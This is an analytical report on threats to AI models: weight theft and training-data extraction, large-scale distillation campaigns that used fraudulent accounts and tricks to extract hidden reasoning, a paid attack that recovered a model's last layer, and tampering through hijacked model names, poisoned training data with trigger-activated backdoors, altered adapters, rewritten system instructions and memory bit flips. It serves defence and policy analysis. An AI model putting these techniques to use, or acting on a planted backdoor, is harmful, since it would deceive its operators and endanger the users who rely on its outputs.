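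The drug-discovery model could keep its value for years because the hospital trained it on laboratory results that nobody else has. But few people could benefit from stealing it. A rival working on the same disease might save months of experiments, though it would still have to make and test the compounds the model suggested. A criminal would probably have to sell the model to such a rival or demand a ransom from the hospital.

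A thief can run either model on private machines without the owner seeing any requests. Selling access to a stolen frontier model is harder to hide, because the model's distinctive answers or a disgruntled employee might give the seller away. A drug company could use the hospital's model for years, and the only visible result might be a patent on a promising molecule. The hospital would struggle to prove where the idea came from.

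The assumption therefore holds better for the drug-discovery model, if the thief is a rival who can use it, than for a frontier model. Stealing a frontier model would most plausibly benefit a state or large company that already has chips and experienced engineers and wants to use the model itself.

### Training data in stolen weights

Stolen weights can also reveal some of the data the model learned from. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) describes an attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that required only the ability to query it. The attack recovered hundreds of passages word for word from the training data, including names, phone numbers and email addresses.

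Someone who holds the weights can query the model without a provider limiting the number of questions or blocking suspicious ones, and can calculate the exact probability the model assigns to any piece of text. If the hospital's model for patient notes leaked, the thief could compare it with the public model the hospital started from. If the hospital's model assigns a much higher probability to a sentence about a named patient than the public model does, that sentence may well have been in the hospital's records. The thief could use this to check a guess, such as whether a politician had received a particular diagnosis.

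The test isn't conclusive, because the tuned model assigns a higher probability to any text in the hospital's style, including notes it has never seen. It works best on passages that appeared many times in the training data, or when the hospital trained the model repeatedly on a small set of notes. A drug-discovery model might reveal secrets in a similar way, since unusual accuracy about certain compounds may mean the hospital tested them in its laboratory.

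The main harm from a stolen adapter may be the exposure of its training data. A hospital's adapter trained on patient notes has little resale value, since another hospital could make its own from the same public model. But if the notes still contained personal details when training began, the hospital would have to treat the theft of the 0.4-gigabyte adapter file as a possible breach of its patients' records.

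## Copying a model's behaviour through its interface

A competitor who can't reach a model's weights can still imitate the model by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The makers of closed models generally forbid customers to build competing models this way, and in 2026 American officials accused Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale.

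### From answers to a second model

Distillation begins with choosing prompts. The student learns mostly what the teacher's answers demonstrate, so someone who wants a student that programs well collects programming tasks. They send these prompts to the teacher, save its answers, and discard wrong or badly formed ones. For code and mathematics, a program can do much of this filtering by running the code or checking the result. They then train the student on the remaining answers, adjusting its weights until it tends to answer such prompts as the teacher did. The student is usually a capable model already, so the answers only need to teach what it lacks.

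A teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts, and the grades serve as rewards in further training. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude this way.

The most valuable material is often the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. It gives the student model, the one being trained to copy, a method that may work on other problems rather than just one result to imitate. DeepSeek measured the benefit in its January 2025 paper on R1. It trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the student solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. The same open model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead, and R1 solved 79.8%. DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, whereas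 outsiders copying a closed model usually have to extract its reasoning by trickery.

Copied models can be less capable than they appear. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters liked them, but they gained little accuracy on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The open models were weak by current standards, and a stronger one can presumably make better use of the same answers.

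Distillation also tends to lose the original model's safeguards. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, warns that a student can acquire a teacher's programming ability with little of its safety training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation could help a student towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected answers contained little about either subject. Anthropic gives no figures for this, and it has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation.

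### The 2024 attack on one layer

An interface can sometimes leak some of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in fees.

A language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token the model could write next:

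scores = last layer × internal list

If the internal list has 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each answer involves 50,000 scores, but those scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. Someone with enough complete sets of scores can count these ways to find the length of the list, called the model's width. They can also work out the model's last layer from the scores, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

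The attack depended on the interface both reporting probabilities for the most likely tokens and letting customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Together, these features let the researchers work out every token's score. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

The researchers had real weights from one layer, but a single layer can't generate text. Distillation produces a working model without any of the original weights. It is also much harder to prevent, because it uses the model's answers, which every customer needs, whereas OpenAI and Google could restrict features that few customers needed.

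### The American accusations

The White House made its April 2026 accusation in NSTM-4, a memorandum from science adviser Michael Kratsios to the heads of federal agencies. It describes foreign entities using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) to extract abilities from American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Kratsios conceded that the copies don't match the originals' full abilities, but wrote that they let foreign companies sell similar models for less. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* described the entities as "cracking into" American networks, although sending a model prompts through a proxy doesn't require breaking into a network.

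The memorandum named no companies, but in September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that since at least late 2024 the six have extracted billions of tokens, in millions of exchanges, from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work.

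The requests reportedly took several routes. Some went directly to the developers' own interfaces, some through cloud providers, and some through aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one interface and strip out details about the user. The companies also used "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that resell access in countries where the developers don't offer it. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers. If one route closed, their software automatically switched to another.

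Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published the first versions of V3 and R1 by January 2025. It may have used the newer models for later updates, but only if the copying continued past mid-2025. The error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact dates, but it doesn't clear DeepSeek of copying.

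Anthropic published its own account the same week. It names seven laboratories and gives counts for five. The averages in this table are each count divided by the number of days.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day | In the US advisory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Yes |
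| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Yes |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | No |
| MiniMax | No count | No count | | Yes |
| SenseTime | No count | No count | | No |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its traffic was more than three times as heavy on the days Anthropic measured. The counts also include exchanges that did not produce training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

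The two lists share five names. StepFun appears only in the advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's account. Neither document explains the difference, but their different scopes account for some of it. Anthropic covers campaigns against its own models that it has detected since February 2026. The agencies cover campaigns against four American developers over a longer period, and date StepFun's activity to late 2025 and early 2026, mostly before Anthropic's period begins. Scope doesn't explain why the agencies left out Xiaomi, whose campaign had ended months before the advisory appeared. They may have had weaker evidence about Xiaomi, or included only companies that several developers had reported.

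Anthropic's figures for Alibaba have grown quickly. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told American lawmakers it had traced 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. If that figure and Anthropic's later total are both right, at least 122 million more exchanges followed in the next eight weeks, or 2.2 million a day. That rate is consistent with Anthropic's reported peak of nearly 3 million a day, though some of the increase may be earlier traffic that Anthropic had traced to Alibaba by September.

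Even at this scale, buying the answers costs little compared with developing a leading model. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had 2,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, each would cost 6 cents at Claude Opus 4.5's launch prices, and all of them about $9 million. Uren reports that Chinese users pay grey-market sellers 70 to 90% less than the official price, which would reduce the total to between $0.9 million and $2.7 million. The student model's developer still has to pay for its own chips, researchers and training.

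Google has reported campaigns that vary similarly in size. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the user's language. Google thinks the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and says its systems recognised the attack as it happened. By September, Google was regularly seeing coordinated campaigns, some with more than 100 million prompts, according to SecurityBrief US. These covered images, audio and video as well as text. The thousandfold difference doesn't measure growth, because Google gave the February campaign as an example and didn't call it the largest.

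Google also focuses less on China. The attempts it described in February came from researchers and companies around the world. When distillers used compromised credentials, their requests came from the accounts of uninvolved customers.

### Why a company's cloud account is useful

A distiller may want a company's account only for its access to a model. Anthropic withholds Claude even from Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a distiller without access may target, for example, a hospital in a supported country that has a payment history and a cloud account that can call Claude. Anthropic reports that proxy services often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, alongside accounts they open with false identities and stolen cards.

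A distillation campaign can spread its requests across many accounts so that each sends relatively few. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which a few programmers using coding assistants could also produce. Proxy services also mix distillation requests with those from other customers. Anthropic found one such service running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

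Cloud platforms make the pattern even harder to see. Anthropic says the proxy networks spread requests across its own interface and other companies' clouds. If a distiller sent part of its traffic through the hypothetical hospital's Bedrock account, Anthropic couldn't compare those prompts with the ones sent to its own interface, because model makers can't read prompts on Bedrock. AWS would have to detect the campaign, but it would see only the part that passed through its own cloud.

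The hospital would pay for the distiller's requests, and the provider might suspend the hospital's account for breaking the rules, even though the distiller was copying Claude rather than anything belonging to the hospital.

Distillers can also expose their own customers' secrets. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude, presenting the answers as those of its own Kimi model, and saving some of the exchanges for training. Over ten days it forwarded almost 300,000 requests. One came from an engineer whose work contained internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same, and that one of the requests it forwarded exposed credentials for a Russian government database. These customers had chosen a Chinese supplier, but their data went to an American company, probably without their knowledge, according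 to Anthropic.

A company that offers a specialised model to outsiders can also be a target. Google gives the example of a model tuned for financial analysis, which a competitor might copy to create a rival product. The hypothetical hospital would run the same risk if it sold predictions from its drug-discovery model. A rival could submit thousands of molecules and train its own model on the scores, without seeing the laboratory results behind them.

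### Whether distillation is espionage

Distillation can count as espionage without a break-in. Whether these campaigns qualify depends on who had permission, who owns the model's answers, how secretly they were collected, and whether a government was behind it.

The evidence that the copying was unauthorised is fairly strong. Anthropic had closed its service to the companies it names, and it forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. It says it traced the campaigns it reported in February through network addresses, payment patterns and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and in the same post it used the findings to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. But its account agrees with the agencies' on five companies, and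 Google has independently described similar methods.

Developers have a weaker case when they claim to own the copied answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms have given customers the rights to the answers they receive, while restricting how customers may use them. American copyright law generally doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without human authorship. Claiming ownership is also awkward for developers because authors, artists and publishers are suing AI companies for training on their work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out.

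The main legal objection is that someone who buys answers and trains a model on them has broken only a contract. That is probably right for a customer who pays full price under their own name. The objection is much weaker when an operation uses stolen cards and keys, because using them is a crime whatever happens to the answers. But the proxy's operator may have committed that crime, and the laboratory may be an ordinary customer of the proxy. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so SenseTime may not even have had a contract with Anthropic to break for those exchanges.

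Developers have a better trade-secret argument over hidden reasoning than over answers, because they sell the answers but try to keep the full reasoning secret. American trade-secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, but allows reverse engineering, working out how a product functions by studying it. A developer would argue that using a fraudulent account to trick a model into revealing its reasoning is misrepresentation. A distiller could reply that putting questions to a product and studying its answers is reverse engineering.

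According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company with no visible link to itself, which sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the shell company's purpose was to collect conversations for training. Using a proxy is much weaker evidence of spying, because anyone in China who wants to use Claude needs one. Uren lists professors, students and hobbyists among the proxies' customers.

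State direction is the weakest part of the case. The agencies write that the companies "likely" acted with the Chinese government's knowledge, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the work. The government could have known about the work without ordering it, and the companies have their own commercial reasons to want better models.

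If the attributions are right, the campaigns are industrial espionage in the broad sense, because competitors secretly collected something they had no permission to take. The published evidence doesn't show that they were state espionage.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, accused the United States of double standards because some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance but said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

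The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies agree that it is legitimate in itself. The charge of double standards is less convincing. DeepSeek, for instance, released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so American companies have permission to distil it. In Xinhua's account, the ministry doesn't address the fake accounts and stolen keys, which are the most serious part of the accusation.

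### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

Uren, drawing on research by Zilan Qian, describes how grey-market suppliers get around identity checks meant to stop people from opening thousands of accounts. The suppliers provide foreign phone numbers and forged documents, and when those fail, agents travel to poorer countries and recruit real people to pass the checks in person. The checks therefore make accounts more expensive but not unobtainable. They also don't stop someone from using a stolen key, because its real owner has already passed them. Anthropic has tightened verification for its student, security researcher and start-up programmes because fraudsters exploited those most, but this also creates more obstacles for honest applicants.

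Developers can instead look for accounts that behave as a group, with shared payment details, synchronised timing or thousands of variations on one prompt. This helped Anthropic catch MiniMax's earlier campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It is less effective at keeping attackers out permanently. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

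Detection will also flag honest customers, because they far outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose a service has 1 million honest accounts and 5,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector flags 95% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 4,750 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be honest. Some of the signs the agencies suggest, such as a new account that immediately runs at full capacity, would also fit a company launching a new product. Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to a particular organisation before acting, which should reduce such mistakes but takes longer.

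Hiding or summarising a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful for training. Distillers have worked hard to get around this, which suggests that it hurts them. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn a coded reference to its reasoning back into the full text. Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before the reasoning. These defences also inconvenience honest developers. A programmer at the hospital who wanted to know why a letter contained a mistake would see only a summary of the model's reasoning, and developers who edit long conversations for ordinary reasons have to work differently.

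The most contentious measure is to secretly give suspected distillers worse answers. The agencies recommend subtle changes, which according to SecureWorld include shallower reasoning, different but correct lines of argument, and variations in style. They want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes, but not the suspects, who would otherwise switch accounts. Google already uses defences that can make a student model perform worse.

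A wrongly suspected customer wouldn't appeal, because they wouldn't know anything had happened. Varying the style of the hospital's letters would do little harm, but shallower reasoning could introduce errors that doctors blame on the model or on their own instructions. Distillers are better prepared than ordinary customers, few of whom run automated quality checks. According to the agencies, distillers run such checks to detect this kind of interference. If developers degrade answers at all, they would do less harm by keeping the answers correct and changing only what makes them useful for training.

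Safeguards on particular abilities have stopped at least one copying attempt. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged less well protected. The agencies want developers, cloud providers and aggregators to share what they know about such campaigns, but SecureWorld points out that competing AI companies have no established way to do so.

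Governments could also punish the companies that benefit. In April, a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Uren thinks action against particular companies is more promising than trying to close the grey market, but doubts that the US will risk its relations with China. In June, the administration held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist. Even effective sanctions would leave the grey market with other customers, whose conversations with Claude its operators could still save and sell as training data.

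## Tampering with a model

Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model, its training data, or the instructions and documents that steer it. People notice a crude change because it makes the model fail, so an attacker who wants the change to last leaves the model working normally except in the one situation they care about. Security researchers call this kind of hidden change a backdoor, and they call the word or circumstance that activates it a trigger.

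The access an attacker needs, and what the owner might notice, depend on what the attacker changes.

| Target | Access the attacker needs | What the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Permission to write to the company's storage, or control of the place it downloads models from | The file no longer matches the approved copy, if anyone compares them |
| Adapter | The same, or a public adapter that the company chooses to install | The same, if the company has an approved copy |
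| Training data or code | A web page that the developer collects, a job labelling examples, or an employee's login | Very little if the poison is a tiny share of the data; failed training runs if the attacker breaks the code |
| Stored instructions | Permission to write to a database or settings file | Altered text that anyone could read, if someone looks |
| Documents the model retrieves | Permission to edit them, which many employees may have | One altered passage among thousands |
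| Values in a processor's memory | The ability to run programs on the same chip | Odd answers that may stop when the model reloads, with no change to any file |

### Replaced files

A company that downloads models by name trusts whoever controls the name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), written for Unit 42, showed how an outsider can take over a name. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a model's name consists of its author's account name and a title. If the author deletes the account, anyone can register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model name.

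Saraf and Balassiano found models in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered abandoned account names and uploaded models containing hidden code. When they deployed these models from the catalogues, the code gave them access to the cloud environments where the models ran. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

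A model's replacement is hardest to notice when the original has moved to a new owner. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so programs that use it keep working. If the previous owner deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, those programs start downloading the attacker's model without interruption.

These were demonstrations, and Saraf and Balassiano report no real victims. After they alerted Google in February 2025, it began scanning daily for models without an author and blocking their deployment. Companies that fetch models by name alone remain exposed. They can instead request a specific version, or check a model once and keep their own copy.

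Cryptographic signing can protect any type of file. Whoever approves a model computes a hash of its file, a short fingerprint that changes if one bit of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. The machine that later loads the model recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has replaced the file since it was signed.

A signature check can catch a swapped model even when the swap is too fast for a person to notice. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a flaw in Vertex AI uploads that Google fixed in April 2026. An attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace the file between the victim's upload and Google's service reading it, and an automated program could react in about 0.8 seconds. A signature check would have caught the replacement if it ran before the service opened the file, because opening it could run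 the attacker's code.

Signing does not protect a model from an intruder who can also use the signing key. If a researcher's login at the hypothetical hospital can both write to the model's bucket and use the key, someone who steals that login can replace the model and sign the replacement. The hospital therefore needs to give those permissions to different people or systems.

### Poisoned training data

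A valid signature proves only that the key's holder signed this exact file. If an attacker has altered the training examples, the hospital's staff will train a compromised model, test it and sign it in good faith, and every later check of the signature will succeed.

An attacker may need surprisingly few poisoned documents to tamper with a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported the largest such experiment at the time, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack counted as successful if a model wrote gibberish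 after the trigger but behaved normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

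Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more to companies that adapt existing models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the requests included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A hospital therefore can't rely on a large set of genuine notes to dilute a few bad ones.

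Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and the experiment didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer.

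The poisoned documents looked like routine technical notes. They presented one command as the normal response to any folder with "anthropic" in its path. The command would download and run a program of the attacker's choice. In testing, each model had 32 attempts at every request that mentioned such a folder. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once for 92.7% of these requests, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the smallest, with 0.6 billion. When requests didn't mention such a folder, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

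A model could reach 92.7% by issuing the command in only about 8% of attempts, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. Hu and colleagues argue that an attacker gets many attempts against a widely used agent and needs only one to succeed. They also used about 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents contained. When they cut it to about the same amount, the largest model still sometimes issued the command.

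Clean training can remove a backdoor in other circumstances. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 2% of the examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests, and the trigger then worked more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, disabled the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived preference training on examples from the same public collection, possibly because those examples concern harmful answers, which are closely related to a backdoor that defeats refusals but have little to do with a rule about folders.

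Larger models can retain some kinds of poison less well than smaller ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes posts in public discussions that made models favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models ten or twenty times larger. A general bias may therefore fade in cases where a narrow rule would persist, though all these models were small by current standards.

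Records of origin cover some of what signing misses. They list where each dataset came from, who changed it, and which code and settings produced the model. If the hospital learns that a contractor inserted false notes, the records show which models it must retrain. But an accurate record can list a poisoned document without anyone realising it is poisoned.

### The ByteDance case

The best-known accusation of sabotage during training is against an insider, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern, who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with its model training, according to Fortune (2024). It then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. TechNode (2024) reports that ByteDance accuses him of tampering with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated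 resources.

A Beijing court accepted the case, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the former intern didn't immediately respond to emails when the suit became public, and that ByteDance declined to comment. No ruling appears to be public, so the tampering and the motive remain allegations.

The scale of the damage is also uncertain. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, the company dismissed rumours on Chinese social media that it had lost millions of dollars and that thousands of chips were affected. ByteDance says the interference affected one research project and no official products. On its account, the intern disrupted training, which doesn't require a backdoor, and nothing suggests that he planted one.

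### An adapter that misreads one drug name

Suppose an intruder changes the adapter that the hospital uses to summarise patient notes. The altered version replaces hydroxyzine, an allergy drug, with hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. If one note in 500 mentions hydroxyzine, a test on 1,000 notes will contain about two such notes. Getting both wrong would lower the score by 0.2 percentage points, a drop small enough to go unnoticed.

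Experiments show that an adapter can pass accuracy tests despite containing a backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a small open model to recognise prompts that try to manipulate an AI system. One training set combined 546 clean examples with 25 poisoned ones. The resulting adapter classified 95.7% of ordinary test prompts correctly, the same as a clean adapter. But when a malicious prompt began with a particular citation of an internet standard, the adapter always classified it as harmless.

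If the intruder replaced the hospital's adapter after staff had approved it, comparing the file with the approved copy would reveal the change immediately. The comparison wouldn't show which drug was affected, but the hospital could restore the approved copy.

Tampering is harder to detect if the intruder poisoned the notes used for tuning, because no clean copy of the new adapter exists. The hospital could run the previous adapter and the new one on the same notes and list every drug name on which they disagree. Two untampered versions will disagree occasionally, but repeated disagreement about one drug would stand out. The comparison fails if the previous adapter has the same fault.

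Staff could also write a few test sentences for every drug the hospital uses. These would catch an adapter that always misreads hydroxyzine, but might miss one that misreads it only in notes from a particular clinic. Lelle had the same problem. His tests separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly when they included phrases similar to the trigger, but without such phrases they caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters, with no false alarms.

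Inspecting the weights doesn't require guessing the trigger, but it is unreliable. One of Lelle's statistical checks identified every poisoned adapter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but did little better than chance for one with 7 billion. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method of hiding backdoors in adapters that a weight scanner called PEFTGuard never detected.

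A newer defence, *LoRAScan* (2026), monitors the adapter while it runs and rejects inputs that cause sudden spikes of activity in a few parts of it. It stopped 98.49% of inputs containing a trigger, with few errors on clean ones. It is less certain to work at the hospital, because a common drug name may not produce the same kind of spike as an artificial trigger phrase.

The most dependable check for this fault would be an ordinary program that, without examining the model, compares each summary with the original note and flags any drug the note doesn't mention. It would flag hydralazine the first time it replaced hydroxyzine, whatever the trigger and whenever the tampering took place. The program would need a list of brand names and abbreviations to avoid false alarms. It also works only because the hospital knows that drug names matter, and it wouldn't catch a summary that left out an allergy.

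### Instructions and documents

An attacker can change a model's answers without touching its weights by editing the text it receives. Companies usually give a model standing instructions about how to answer and what to refuse. In March 2026, the security startup CodeWall announced that it could have rewritten the instructions for Lilli, an assistant the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff.

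According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, its AI agent gained read and write access to the entire production database of Lilli, McKinsey's platform, within two hours and without a password. The agent exploited an old type of flaw, in which a program runs part of a user's request as a database command. The database also held Lilli's instructions, and CodeWall says an attacker could have used this access to distort financial advice, remove restrictions or make Lilli slip confidential information into its answers. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed any instructions.

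McKinsey (2026) confirmed the flaw and says it fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data. CodeWall says 46.5 million chat messages were accessible, including discussions of client work. Both accounts could be true if CodeWall could have read the messages but didn't. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* reports both accounts without resolving the difference. Neither company reports that anyone received a manipulated answer.

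CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, also writes that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". That depends on the database, since many can record every change if the owner turns the feature on. Instructions are much easier to check than weights, because they are short and people can read them. A company can keep an approved copy elsewhere and have a program compare it with the live version every few minutes. It can also limit which parts of the software have permission to change the instructions. The flaw in Lilli was in a function that saved users' searches, which did not need that permission.

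Documents a model retrieves are harder to protect this way, because people are supposed to edit them. If the hospital's letter software looks up treatment guidelines, anyone who can edit a guideline can change what patients read. Lilli's document collection was split into 3.68 million passages, far too many for a person to review. An edit history would let the company trace a bad answer to an altered passage, but only after someone had noticed that the answer was bad.

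### Faults in memory

A running model's weights are in the memory of a graphics chip, where an attacker may be able to alter them without opening the model file, using a technique called Rowhammer. Memory stores each bit as an electrical charge, and rapidly rereading one row of cells can make charge leak from the next row until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics chip, the Nvidia A6000. They flipped only eight bits, but a single flip could cut an image-recognition model's accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. A flip can do this much damage when it hits the highest bit of a weight's exponent. In a common 16-bit format, that multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655 and overwhelms the numbers around it.

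The attacker had to run programs on the same chip as the victim, with error correction switched off. Error correction stores extra bits so the memory can repair a single wrong one. It can slow these chips by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two cloud providers rented out such chips with error correction off by default.

GPUBreach used bit flips to gain control of all the chip's memory. The researchers then altered one instruction in a widely used Nvidia software library, which reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. They could also read a language model's weights. An attacker with this much control doesn't depend on which bits happen to flip and could presumably write any weights they liked.

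Error correction stopped both attacks, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) got past it. The new attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation chips, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At that rate, two or three errors sometimes fall in the same small block, which is more than error correction can repair. On an A6000 with error correction on, the researchers caused about one fatal error an hour and showed that an ordinary user could take control of the system. Nvidia has since updated its guidance, according to a security notice from the research-computing network OSG (2026).

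All of these attacks were laboratory demonstrations on workstation chips. Larger models usually run on server chips with a different type of memory, and nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on that memory when the GPUBreach paper was written. A company that rents a whole machine doesn't share its chip with other customers, though malicious software inside the company could still attack the chip.

Making a model fail is also much easier than making it give wrong answers about just one subject. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) found that fewer than 50 bit flips could change the answer to a chosen question and little else. In one example, the model named William Henry Harrison as the first American president but answered other questions correctly. The same approach might alter a single drug name in a model's answers. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights, shares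 the machine it runs on and can flip exactly the right bits.

*Invisible Hands* (2025) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the model's weights when choosing which bits to flip, and uses a hospital that keeps its model secret as an example. According to *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), some flips that do less damage to accuracy make models produce blank spaces or line breaks unusually often, which can reveal the tampering.

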